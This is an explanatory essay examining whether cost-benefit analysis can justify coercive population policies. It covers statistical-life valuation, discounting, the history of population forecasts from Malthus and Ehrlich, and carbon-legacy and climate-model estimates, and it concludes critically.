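# Can Cost-Benefit Reasoning Justify Coercive Population Policy?

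## What is the cost-benefit argument for coercive population policy?

A population policy is a government measure to change the size or make-up of a population. Most aim at births, and most leave the decision to parents. The government may open clinics, send girls to school or pay an allowance for each child. A coercive policy uses force or serious penalties to change how many children people have, or who has them. China's government set legal limits on family size, India's ran a mass sterilisation drive during the Emergency of 1975–77, and many American states passed laws to sterilise people whom officials considered unfit to be parents.

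Defenders of coercive population policies have usually argued that the births prevented would have done more harm than the force did, so the force was worth it. Engineers and health ministries use the same reasoning, called cost-benefit analysis, for flood walls and vaccines, and few people object to it there. Whether it can support a conclusion about forced sterilisation depends on several separate claims, some factual and some moral.

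Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. Where few children die young, a rate of about 2.1 keeps a population steady in the long run. According to the United Nations' *Report of the International Conference on Population and Development* (1995), the average in developing countries fell from six or seven children per woman in the 1960s to three or four by 1994.

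### From information to force

In *Population Engineering and the Fight against Climate Change* (2016), the philosophers Hickey, Rieder and Earl place the measures a state could take on a "coercion spectrum", which runs roughly as follows, from mildest to harshest:

| Measure | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Education and health care | Schools girls, supplies contraception | Middle East and North Africa: total fertility rate down from about 7 in 1960 to about 3 in 2006 |
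| Persuasion | Runs posters, broadcasts and school campaigns | Singapore's slogan "Two is enough" |
| Payments | Gives cash or goods to people who delay births or accept sterilisation | India in the 1960s: cash, clothing and electronics |
| Penalties | Charges more, or withdraws benefits, after a set number of children | Singapore in the 1970s: higher delivery fees for each extra child, no maternity leave after three or more |
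| Force | Sterilises people or ends pregnancies without consent | Secret sterilisation of women in Uzbekistan |

The line between paying people and forcing them is hard to draw. Hickey and colleagues call an offer coercive when refusing it has consequences so severe that the person is not really free to refuse. The same fee can therefore coerce one family but not another, and they note that Singapore's penalties were a heavy burden on poor mothers while the rich hardly noticed them. Kates (2004) reports in *Reproductive Liberty and Overpopulation* that some advocates of reproductive rights also count payments to poor women, group pressure and heavy propaganda as coercion.

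The biologist Garrett Hardin defined coercion just as broadly, for the opposite purpose. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) he counted taxes and parking meters as coercion, and recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". This broad definition makes coercion easy to defend, because nearly everyone tolerates parking meters. But approving of parking meters gives us very little reason to approve of forced sterilisation, because a woman sterilised by the state loses the ability to have children, while a driver who ignores a meter only loses some money.

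### From Malthus to Cairo

Andersson, Brandstedt and Torpman (2021), in *Review article*, trace the academic debate to the 1798 *Essay on the Principle of Population* by Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist. Malthus thought that food supply grows at best by equal amounts while population multiplies, so extra food feeds more people instead of making people better off.

The large population programmes came after the Second World War. In 1958 Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover published a simulation of population growth and economic development. Merchant and Grace (2024), in *Attending to history in climate change–demography research*, describe how demographers used it to convince heads of state across the poorer countries that they could not develop without lower birth rates. In the 1960s demographers advised family planning programmes whose explicit purpose was to cut national birth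 rates, not to give couples the contraception they wanted. American corporate interests funded the research, and American businessmen and diplomats feared that population growth abroad threatened US security and economic dominance. Merchant and Grace conclude that demographers constructed the problem out of incomplete data and racist assumptions. The funding alone doesn't prove this, since a claim can suit American interests and still be true. Their better evidence is research from the 1980s, which found no automatic link between population growth and either economic growth or environmental damage, because social and political institutions always affected the outcome.

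Calls for compulsion peaked around 1968. In that year Hardin published his essay, and Paul and Anne Ehrlich, in *The Population Bomb*, discussed adding temporary sterilants to water supplies or staple foods, with the government rationing the antidote. Such books soon followed a formula, which Todd (1972), an opponent of compulsion, compared in *Population Policy* to those of detective stories and westerns. They began with alarming projections, described spoiled landscapes and overcrowding, then turned to the failings of voluntary family planning, and ended by calling for a law. Todd complained that hardly any of the writers explained how the state would enforce it. At a United Nations conference in 1974, governments of poorer countries rejected the economic case for population control, but the biggest coercive campaigns, India's and China's, came later.

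The official consensus turned against them in September 1994, at the International Conference on Population and Development in Cairo. The conference drew 11,000 participants, and 179 governments adopted its Programme of Action, according to the tenth-anniversary edition of the *Programme of Action adopted at the International Conference on Population and Development* from the UN Population Fund (UNFPA). The governments affirmed a "basic right to decide freely and responsibly" how many children to have and when. They agreed that coercion has "no part to play" in family planning, and that states should not impose targets or quotas on clinics for recruiting clients. A United Nations conference in Tehran had proclaimed nearly the same right in 1968, but governments now gave it a new priority. IISD's *Summary report, 5–13 September 1994* (1994), a record of the negotiations, dates the change to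 a preparatory meeting, where delegates moved the focus from family planning to reproductive health as a whole.

The governments at Cairo accepted much of the older diagnosis but disputed the remedy. They still held that slower population growth had given many countries time to fight poverty and protect the environment, and they expected their programme to keep world population below the United Nations' medium projection. But they thought people would make responsible choices for themselves if they had information and services, whereas most schemes of rewards and penalties had barely changed fertility.

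Philosophers have since reopened the question, mostly because of environmental damage and climate change. Hickey and colleagues defend persuasion and payments but think plainly coercive measures are almost always wrong. Kates goes further and calls for a global agreement that strictly regulates reproduction.

### Harms, costs and other people's children

Cost-benefit analysis compares policies by adding up their gains and losses on one scale, usually money. Because a policy's effects are uncertain, analysts multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results to get an expected value. Suppose a town has a 1 in 10 chance of a flood that would do $50 million of damage. Its expected loss is 0.1 × $50 million, or $5 million. A $3 million wall that cuts the chance to 1 in 50 would reduce the expected loss to $1 million. The wall is worth building because it saves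 $4 million in expected losses. Spending another $2 million to eliminate the remaining risk would not be worthwhile, because it would reduce expected losses by only $1 million.

A government that blames some harm on births can remove the harm, reduce it or accept it. If it thinks that population growth will bring hunger, it can make rules about who may have a child to try to stop or slow the growth. It can also leave birth rates alone and either accept whatever hunger follows or deal with it by other means.

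The usual argument for government involvement in births is that they have external costs, which are costs that a decision imposes on people who did not make it. Hardin explained this with a pasture shared by all the herdsmen of a village. Each herdsman keeps nearly the whole gain from an extra animal, but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Suppose the animal brings its owner $100 and does $150 of damage, which ten herdsmen share equally. The owner gains $100 and loses $15, so he adds the animal, although the village as a whole loses $50. Every other herdsman makes the same calculation, and together they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought the same was true of children, with parents enjoying the benefits and everyone sharing the pressure on land, water and air.

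External costs also matter politically. *Foundations of Fertility Policy* describes a strong American tradition of keeping government out of family matters that have no significant effect beyond the family. Under that tradition, there would be little basis for compulsion if parents bore the whole cost of their children.

### The argument, step by step

With these terms in hand, the case for coercion runs as follows.

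1. If births continue at the present rate, they will do serious harm to other people.
2. Leaving births alone is also a choice, and a government that makes it is responsible for the harm that follows.
3. A coercive policy would reduce the harm.
4. The reduction is worth more than everything the policy costs, including what it costs the people whom the state forces.
5. No milder measure would reduce the harm enough, or soon enough.
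6. Therefore the government is justified in using force.

Andersson and colleagues report that the philosopher Robin Attfield has made nearly this argument about China's birth limits. He argued that voluntary measures would not have been enough and that uncontrolled growth would have ended in catastrophe. The same reasoning could also be used to raise births. Merchant and Grace observe that economists now call for more births in richer countries, to keep the old from outnumbering the young too heavily. A government could start from the premise that there are too few births and argue for forcing people to have children. Hickey and colleagues already count criminal bans on abortion among the coercive measures that raise births.

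Todd found a somewhat different list of assumptions in the American books of his day. One was that ordinary people cannot be relied on to understand their own interests, so somebody has to tell them. The cost-benefit version does not need this assumption, because Hardin's herdsmen ruin the pasture by acting on interests they understand well.

The claim that births will do serious harm is a forecast, which evidence can confirm or refute. Ecological damage depends on how many people there are, how much each of them consumes and what technology they use, so a government that attributes all of the damage to births overstates the benefit of reducing them.

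The claim about inaction is mostly moral, though it looks factual. A government that could act and doesn't has made a decision. But many people think it is worse for a state to sterilise a woman against her will than to fail to prevent an equally large harm, and demographic data can't settle whether they are right.

Whether a coercive policy would reduce the harm is a factual question, but a hard one to answer. Defenders of such policies count averted births, the births a policy prevented. Nobody can observe these, so researchers have to estimate a counterfactual, what would have happened without the policy. Birth rates in developing countries fell steeply between the 1960s and the 1990s, and researchers who estimate the counterfactual carelessly will credit the policy with a decline that was coming anyway.

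Weighing the reduction against the costs involves both facts and values, and at this step a reader can most easily mistake a moral judgement for a measurement. Researchers can estimate how many abortions officials would force on women, but how much one forced abortion counts against a small rise in average income is a moral judgement. Analysts must also decide whether a person who is never born has lost anything.

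Cost-benefit arguments can also leave out relevant outcomes. Kates argues from prudence that if the optimists about resources turn out to be right, a smaller population will still have left the planet healthier and less crowded, and if they are wrong, growth will have done far too much harm. She leaves out the possibility that the optimists were right and governments had already overridden people's decisions about children for very little benefit. Enforcement can also cause harm. The philosopher David Benatar believes that existence brings more suffering than joy and that people should stop having children, but he warned that compulsory abortion would lead women to hide their pregnancies and give birth without proper medical care.

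The claim that nothing milder would work is again factual, and defenders of stronger measures usually base it on speed. Hickey and colleagues point out that education and health care have taken decades to lower fertility. They cite models in which world population would still come close to the projected 10.9 billion in 2100 even if every country had such programmes within a few years. They use this to defend payments and persuasion, but an advocate of force could use it too. It supports force less than it seems to, because the children already alive will grow up and have children of their own, so force also works slowly. The evidence for voluntary measures is also stronger than this argument assumes. The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Population policy*, compared India and China and found that women's literacy and paid work reduce birth rates more reliably than coercion, and often much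 faster. A fair search for milder measures would also have to include some that leave births alone, such as cleaner technology or lower consumption.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without an unstated moral rule that a government may do whatever produces the best balance of gains over costs. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, accept something close to this rule. On their view, as Andersson and colleagues explain, a coercive policy is justified if and only if it leads to better consequences than every alternative, including no policy. Libertarians reject the rule because they think people have rights against interference that good overall results cannot override, though some would allow force as a form of self-defence against parents who impose costs on others. Sen took a position between the two in *Fertility and Coercion* (1996). He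 accepted that a state might violate reproductive rights if not doing so would have dire consequences, but he found that the disasters Malthus and Ehrlich had predicted had not happened.

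## How does cost-benefit analysis decide which harms to remove and which to accept?

It is fairly easy to compare the cost of a flood wall with the damage it prevents to houses, because houses have market prices. Most of the harms that governments regulate are deaths and injuries, which have no market price, so analysts need to assign them a dollar value before weighing them against costs.

### Pricing a small risk

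Economists put a price on small changes in risk, not on lives. Suppose a city of 100,000 people can clean its water supply, which would cut each resident's chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, and each resident would pay $100 for that. Together they would pay $10 million, and the city could expect one fewer death, though no one would know whose death it had prevented. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death prevented.

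Robinson (1986) explains in *Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life* that a person can put an infinite value on her own life and still accept a slightly higher risk of death for a modest sum. Most estimates of the value of a life come from wages. If workers in a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year earn $1,000 more than similar workers in safer jobs, the implied value is $10 million, though nobody has agreed to die for that amount. Other researchers use surveys, or study what people pay for safer cars and bicycle helmets.

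In 1986, published estimates of the value of a statistical life varied so much that, as Robinson noted, they could justify or reject almost any programme. There is much more evidence now. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, cites a review of 277 studies covering 49 countries in its report *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective since March 2026, gives a US figure of $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes rise.

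A single value per death treats the death of a child and the death of an 85-year-old as equal losses. The main alternative is to count years of healthy life. Health economists score a year in full health as 1 and death as 0, with illness somewhere between, so ten years at a score of 0.7 count as seven healthy years. The two methods can rank the same choices differently. Suppose a clinic can save either eight people in their eighties, who each have eight healthy years left, or one child who has 70 left. A value per death favours saving the older patients by eight to one, while counting healthy years favours saving the child by 70 to 64.

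The drawback of this approach is that old and disabled people count for less, because saving them yields fewer or lower-scoring years. US regulators have mostly avoided it for that reason. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economists Kniesner and Viscusi recall the outcry in 2003 when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) placed a lower value on preventing the deaths of people over 65.

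### Buying safety until it costs too much

Once a prevented death has a dollar value, analysts can work out how much to spend on safety. For example, a highways department might be considering three possible improvements to a dangerous road and value each prevented death at $14.2 million.

| Improvement | Cost | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash barriers | $20 million | 5 | $4 million |
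| Lighting | $24 million | 2 | $12 million |
| Straightening the bends | $30 million | 1 | $30 million |

The department should install the barriers and the lighting and leave the bends alone, although it expects someone to die there as a result. The usual justification is that the $30 million saved could prevent more deaths elsewhere. At the barriers' cost per death prevented, it could prevent seven. But the money may go to something unrelated to safety, and then the only justification is that people would rather spend it on other things than on so small a cut in risk.

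The department has to judge each improvement separately. All three together cost $74 million and prevent eight deaths worth $113.6 million, so they pass, but only because the net gain from the barriers offsets the net loss from the bends. Dropping the bends raises the total net gain from $39.6 million to $55.4 million. A government could make the same mistake with births if it evaluated clinics, girls' schooling and forced sterilisation as one programme, which might pass even if the force did only harm.

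A 2024 US rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars easily passes a cost-benefit test. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, regulators estimated that it would prevent 362 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries at a cost of about $354 million a year, or just under $1 million per death prevented. At the Transportation Department's 2020 value of $11.6 million per death prevented, preventing the deaths alone is worth about $4.2 billion, roughly twelve times the cost. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that regulators nevertheless proposed in November to move the deadline from 2029 to 2031 because the technology had progressed less than they expected.

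A 2022 rule on the cords of made-to-order window blinds, which can strangle young children, fails a cost-benefit test. Kniesner and Viscusi put the deaths at about nine a year, only some of which the rule would have prevented. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023) gives the Commission's own estimates as $23 million a year in benefits against $54.4 million to $129 million in costs. The Commission adopted the rule anyway, arguing in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that compliance would cost as little as $24 per household about every ten years. But across many households these small costs add up to a large total, which the Commission had already counted.

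A federal appeals court struck down the rule on blinds, according to the *Joint Statement of Commissioners Peter A Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024). The two commissioners were objecting to new guidance under which the Commission doubled the value of a statistical life for anyone under 18, to as much as $26 million. One reason for the increase was that society gives priority to children's safety, according to the Harvard Center for Health Decision Science's *Consumer Agency Doubles Values for Reducing Children's Risks*. Kniesner and Viscusi had already accused the Commission of changing the value to get the answer it wanted. They noted that even doubling it would not have justified the rule, though tripling it came close.

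Caring more about children's deaths is a reasonable moral view, but building it into a price makes it look like a measurement, and most readers of the final total will never notice the moral judgment.

### Harms that come later

Many policies cost money now and prevent harm decades later. Analysts mark down the later amounts by a discount rate, a yearly percentage. If r is the discount rate, an amount V that arrives in t years has a present value of

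V / (1 + r)ᵗ

At a 3% discount rate, a dollar 40 years away is worth 1 / 1.03⁴⁰, or about 31 cents today. At 7% it is worth about 7 cents. The basic reason for discounting is that money can earn a return. If 31 cents is invested at 3%, it grows to about a dollar in 40 years.

The choice of discount rate can decide the outcome. Suppose a government can spend $5 million today to prevent one death in 40 years, a benefit valued at $14.2 million. That benefit is worth $6.4 million today at 2%, $4.4 million at 3% and less than $1 million at 7%, so the policy passes only at 2%. Children cost money early and contribute decades later, so the rate matters just as much when economists value a birth.

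Some philosophers object to discounting future deaths, arguing that a death in 40 years is as bad for the person who dies as a death today. The usual reply is that without discounting deaths, a government would never spend its budget. If money grows every year and a death always costs the same to prevent, the government could always save more people by investing for another year. This is a good argument for discounting budgets, but it doesn't show that people who live later matter less.

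US discount rates for regulatory analysis have changed twice in recent years. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on such analysis, set them at 3% and 7%. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that 3% reflects how much people prefer benefits now to benefits later, and 7% reflects the average pre-tax return on private capital. The 2023 revision replaced both with a default of 2%, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that experts questioned the order under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, but EPA was using 3% and 7% in January 2026.

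### Winners who could pay

Nearly every policy makes somebody worse off, so governments would do very little if they could act only when nobody lost. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker standard, under which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose a reservoir is worth $100 million to a city and costs the farmers in the flooded valley $60 million. The city could pay the farmers in full and still be $40 million better off, so the reservoir passes.

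The project passes the test whether or not the city compensates the farmers for the land they lost, and Robinson notes that in most cases nobody pays. Defenders of the test often reply that people who lose from one project will gain from others, so over many projects nearly everyone comes out ahead. This reply works if losses fall more or less at random, but not if the same people lose each time. Penalties for having children tend to fall hardest on the poor, as Singapore's delivery fees did.

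Another answer is to give more weight to the gains and losses of poorer people. If the farmers have a third of the city residents' income, and a dollar is worth three times as much to them, their $60 million loss counts as $180 million and the reservoir fails the cost-benefit test. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 recommended similar weights, and the 2025 order covered them too.

Income also affects what people will pay for safety. If residents of a rich district would each pay $300 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and residents of a poor district only $30, the implied value of a statistical life is $30 million in the rich district and $3 million in the poor one. A government that used those figures would put every incinerator in the poor district. US agencies avoid this by using one average value for everyone, whatever their age, race or income. I think that is the right choice, but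 the agencies made it for reasons of fairness, and the willingness-to-pay method did not require it.

Until the early 1970s most economists used a badly flawed method, the human capital approach, which valued a life at the person's expected future earnings. Robinson quotes estimates for 1972 in which a college-educated white man in his late twenties was valued at $475,000. A white man of that age who had dropped out of high school was valued at $248,000, a black man with the same schooling at $165,000 and a black woman at $108,000. Economists valued housewives at the wages of maids and cooks.

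### The argument with Kelman

In 1981 Steven Kelman of Harvard published an ethical critique of cost-benefit analysis in the magazine *Regulation*. He concluded that some actions are right even when their costs exceed their benefits, and that governments should not support efforts to put dollar values on things that aren't bought and sold. He also thought that regulators were already paying enough attention to costs and benefits.

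In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, one of several replies in the next issue, DeLong argued that officials need not be utilitarians to use the method, because they will better promote whatever they value if they know the consequences of their choices. He also argued that talk of rights hides questions of degree. Cleaner air might let one asthmatic stay in a city but eliminate 1,000 jobs, or let 1,000 asthmatics stay but eliminate one job. Someone who simply asserts a right to clean air cannot distinguish these cases. Kelman could answer that numbers matter to him too, but he would then need a way to compare asthmatics with jobs, which is what the economists were offering.

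Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission, Butters, Calfee and Ippolito, replied that refusing to put a price on lives can lead to more deaths, because governments will then overlook cheap ways of saving people. They also defended the method on democratic grounds, arguing that "government must act as an agent of the citizens". On this view, the prices have authority because they come from the people the policy affects. The method is therefore awkward for a state that wants to override people's own decisions about children, because the state would have to rely on what other citizens would pay to have fewer children around them.

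The economist Robert Solow's reply to Kelman matters most for coercion. Solow thought Kelman was hinting that economists would justify killing widows and orphans if the benefits exceeded the costs. He answered that the textbooks allow ethical or political principles to override the result, and that a judgement about who gains and who loses can override it too. This is a good defence of cost-benefit analysis, but it means that a defender of forced sterilisation must show that no such principle applies, as well as a favourable total.

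### Deaths without a price

The Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its doubled dollar value for children in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites thin evidence, an arbitrary drop in value on a person's eighteenth birthday and the risk of losing in court. None of the surveys behind the doubling concerned product injuries. The Commission added that it can still give priority to children openly when it chooses which hazards to regulate, instead of through a higher dollar value.

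EPA made a larger change in January 2026. In its analysis of a rule for gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine airborne particles (PM2.5), though it would still estimate the tons emitted. EPA argued that its earlier figures had given "a false sense of precision", especially where it had used one national average benefit for each ton of pollution. It kept the costs in dollars, and estimated that the rule would save between $34 million and $87 million at a 3% discount rate.

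Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) quotes an agency spokesperson who said that leaving out the dollar value of health benefits is not the same as ignoring health. Officials can still consider effects such as asthma before they decide, but a benefit without a dollar value counts as zero in the total. Resources for the Future points out that EPA had reported ranges for decades, and that the costs are uncertain too. EPA is right that a national average per ton is crude, but a crude estimate should be reported with a wide range, and zero is a worse estimate than any figure in that range.

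Leaving out health benefits can reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis. When EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it expected to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and gain up to $46 billion in 2032. Valued at about $10 million each, the prevented deaths make up nearly all of that gain. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that recent and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant standards will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant standards, the lost health benefits are worth more than twice what EPA expects the rollback to save.

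### What changes when the policy is about births

In the water supply example, the same 100,000 people live in the city whether or not it cleans the water, and each of them can say what the change is worth. A policy on births, however, changes who will exist. Someone who is never born has no income or willingness to pay, and can neither give nor receive compensation. The result can reverse depending on whether analysts count the life that person would have had, and surveys and wage data can't tell them whether to count it.

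Forced sterilisation is also harder to price than a small risk of death. Analysts derive the value of a statistical life from the money people accept in exchange for small risks. They cannot simply scale up from those risks to forced sterilisation, which is a certain harm to a particular woman who has not agreed to it. They could ask what she would pay to avoid it, but a woman with $500 can pay no more than $500. Or they could ask how much money she would need to agree to it, and she might say a million dollars, or that no sum would be enough.

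Kelman observed that people value losing what they already have differently from gaining it. Solow replied, correctly, that economics textbooks already have a measure for each case, but analysts still have to choose between them. If the decision to have a child belongs to the woman, the harm to her is measured by the payment she would accept to give it up, and if no amount would be enough, the policy fails the compensation test. If the decision belongs to the state, the harm is measured by what she would pay to be exempt, which can never be more than she is able to pay.

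## How large is the harm that births are said to cause, and how good were the forecasts?

Whatever price analysts put on a forced sterilisation, anyone who defends it on cost-benefit grounds must show that it prevents a larger harm. That harm lies in the future, so defenders have to forecast it. Writers have made such forecasts since the eighteenth century.

### Malthus and Condorcet

The marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, raised the problem before Malthus did. In a sketch of human progress published in 1795, after his death, he admitted that population might one day outgrow its means of support. He didn't expect this to end in misery, because he thought that by then education would have spread and people would choose to have fewer children, understanding that they owed them a happy life and not merely existence.

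Malthus named Condorcet on the title page of his 1798 *Essay* as one of the writers he was answering. He thought only hardship, or the fear of it, held population down. In later editions he conceded that people might delay marriage, but in 1830 he still saw no reason why anything except difficulty in getting the necessities of life would discourage early marriage and large families.

The dispute matters for coercion because a government that agrees with Malthus has to choose between hardship and force, while one that agrees with Condorcet can build schools and expect births to fall. So far the evidence favours Condorcet. The world had about 1 billion people in 1800 and 8.2 billion in 2024, and people are much better fed now. As people became richer and better educated they had fewer children, whereas Malthus expected them to have more. *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues,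 2025) reports that two-thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is below the replacement rate. Malthus described the centuries before him fairly well, but the pattern was breaking down in England as he wrote.

### The famines of the 1970s

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes governments began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

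The death rate fell instead, from about 13 per 1,000 people in the late 1960s to under 11 by 1980, and it is about 8 now. Famines in Cambodia, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and elsewhere killed a few million people in the 1970s, a small fraction of what Ehrlich forecast. In the mid-1990s Sen calculated that food production per head had risen since about 1980 by 3% worldwide, and by 23% in India and 39% in China, the two countries whose populations had most alarmed Western writers.

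Later figures show the same pattern. According to Global Agriculture's *Availability of calories*, food available per person rose from 2,330 kilocalories a day to 2,908 in the fifty years to 2016–18, while world population more than doubled. UNICEF (2026) reports that 7.8% of people, about 645 million, went hungry in 2025, down from 8.6% in 2022. Famines often killed over 10 million people per decade until the 1960s and now kill one or two million, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. But famine deaths have risen lately. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* reports as many deaths in the latest five years as from 1990 to 2000, and the famine in Sudan will add to them.

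Ehrlich said that programmes to improve crops would come too late to prevent disaster. Governments and foundations paid for better wheat and rice, and the success of these programmes counts against his forecast, even if his warning helped to prompt them, as his defenders can argue. His mistake was to treat food production as nearly fixed, as Malthus had done.

Ehrlich also thought the United States should have pressed India to sterilise all men with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause". India would have sterilised millions of men to prevent the famine he forecast, which did not come. The policy would also have worked too slowly, because it could only have reduced the number of small children in the 1970s, and the adults whom Ehrlich expected to starve were already alive. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, concludes that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population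 influenced oppressive policies.

### How many people can the Earth support?

A better argument for worrying about births today concerns the environment. *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026), which Ehrlich co-authored, is a recent version of it. Bradshaw and colleagues compared the size of the world population with its yearly growth rate. Until about 1950 the growth rate rose as the population grew, and since 1962 it has fallen. If the trend since 1962 continues, growth will stop at 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076. They take the sustainable population to be about 2.5 billion, the size at which growth was fastest before 1950.

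This is weak evidence that there are too many people. Growth slowed largely because parents chose smaller families, and the date when they began to do so doesn't show how many people the land can feed. In *Reply to comment on ‘Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity’* (2026), Bradshaw and colleagues answer a similar objection from Haubrock. They mention the Indian state of Kerala, where fertility had fallen to about 1.8 births per woman by 1991 despite modest incomes, and credit education, public health services and the empowerment of women. In rich Saudi Arabia, fertility averaged about 5.8 between 1980 and 2000. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks only wealth lowers fertility, but it supports Condorcet's explanation better than it supports crowding as the cause.

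They also concede that their environmental correlations do not prove cause, and that any estimate of a sustainable population involves values, because it depends on how much each person may consume. Their second line of evidence, the ecological footprint, shows why. It measures how many Earths it would take to supply what people now use, and their figures imply about 1.7. Cutting either the population or consumption per person by 41% would bring this down to one Earth.

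The case for local damage is more convincing. Where poor farmers share a forest, a pasture or a well, more families can mean less wood, grass and water for each, and they cannot easily buy what they lack. In sub-Saharan Africa, where populations are growing fastest, food supply per person was only 2,386 kilocalories a day in 2016–18 and had hardly risen in ten years.

In *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (2026), the economist Kevin Kuruc accepts that shared resources are easy to ruin but denies that having fewer users would protect them. He points out that tiny bands of early humans probably hunted many large mammals to extinction, while some very large populations have cleaned up their air and water by making and enforcing rules. He also estimates how much scarce resources hold back incomes, using the share of world income that went to owners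 of natural resources over the last fifty years. That share was between 2.5% and 7.5%, which suggests that a 1% smaller population would make the average person only about 0.05% richer.

That estimate covers only resources that have owners and prices, so it leaves out the loss of a stable climate or a wild species. It also doesn't reflect how much more land matters to a subsistence farmer than to the average person. Even so, the estimate is so small that scarcity of ordinary resources can no longer justify coercion in most countries.

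### The carbon legacy of a child

The climate is the most important unpriced resource. Hassan (2024), in *Population, consumption and climate colonialism*, rightly says that population and consumption multiply each other, so it is a mistake to call either the real cause. In 2018 the average American emitted 16.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the average Indian 2.0 and the average African 1.1.

The best-known estimate of the emissions that one birth adds comes from Murtaugh and Schlax (2009), in *Reproduction and the carbon legacies of individuals*. They assume that parents are responsible for their descendants' emissions in proportion to how closely they are related. A mother is therefore responsible for half of her child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, and (1/2)ⁿ of those of a descendant n generations away.

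They then simulated 10,000 family lines for each of the eleven most populous countries, using the United Nations' fertility projections, and added up the weighted years that the descendants would live. In the United States, one child adds about 470 such years. The average American emitted about 20.2 tonnes a year in 2005. If that rate never changed, the child would add about 9,441 tonnes to the mother's "carbon legacy", which is 5.7 times what she emits in her own life.

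The result depends heavily on the emissions of people who will live decades or centuries from now. Murtaugh and Schlax therefore also considered a scenario in which emissions per person fall to 0.5 tonnes a year by 2100, and one in which they rise by half.

| Tonnes of CO₂ added per child | Emissions per head fall | Stay at 2005 level | Rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 562 | 9,441 | 12,730 |
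| Russia | 295 | 2,498 | 3,497 |
| China | 228 | 1,384 | 2,023 |
| India | 87 | 171 | 231 |
| Nigeria | 73 | 110 | 157 |

The American figure is 17 times larger if emissions stay constant than if they fall. On the constant path, having one fewer child saves about 19 times as much as six changes to a household's car, windows, lights, refrigerator and recycling, which together save about 490 tonnes over a lifetime. On the falling path it saves only slightly more than they do, though cleaner cars and power stations would also reduce the savings from those changes. The average American emitted 16.9 tonnes in 2018, slightly less than the roughly 17.5 tonnes on the falling path for that year. These two figures come from different datasets, and the hardest cuts are still ahead, but the constant path is clearly out of date.

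Newspapers and philosophers often repeat another number, from Wynes and Nicholas (2017), who found that having one fewer child saves 58.6 tonnes a year. It depends on the same assumption. Dividing each of the constant-path totals for the United States, Russia and Japan by the parent's life expectancy and averaging the three results gives 58.6.

The method also counts the same emissions more than once. A woman's emissions count in full toward her own footprint, by half toward her mother's legacy and by a quarter toward her grandmother's. This doesn't matter when one person compares her own choices, but a government can't add up its citizens' legacies to find out how much warming a birth limit would prevent. According to Oregon State University, the researchers said they were not advocating government controls.

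If carbon emissions were the reason for coercion, the table also suggests that coercion should start with American parents, since an American child adds 55 times as much carbon as an Indian one. As Hassan stresses, India will probably not stay so poor, but the governments that limited births did so in countries where emissions per head were low.

### How much would fewer people change warming?

Budolfson and colleagues compared two futures in a standard model of the climate and the economy. In one, world population follows the United Nations' projection and then shrinks, with fertility settling at 1.66 children per woman. In the other, fertility immediately rises to replacement in every country where it is below that level, and world population levels off at about 13.5 billion. By 2200 the second world has 6 billion more people and is 0.08°C warmer, at 4.25°C above pre-industrial temperatures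 compared with 4.17°C.

The difference is small because populations change slowly. Even after a sudden worldwide jump in fertility, the larger population is only 10% bigger by about 2080 and 17% bigger by 2100, and by then each person emits much less. The researchers show this with a simple formula for all the carbon dioxide that people will ever emit:

total = H + E / (d − g)

Here H is total emissions to date, E is current annual emissions, d is the yearly rate at which emissions per head fall, and g is the population growth rate. H is about 50 times E. If emissions per head fall by 1.8% a year and the population shrinks by 0.2% a year, future emissions are E / 0.02, or another 50 years' worth at the current level, for a total of 100. If a government could use force to make the population shrink twice as fast, future emissions would be E / 0.022, or about 45 years' worth, and the total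 would fall by less than 5%. If emissions per head fell by only 0.8% a year, the same change would cut the total by about 11%.

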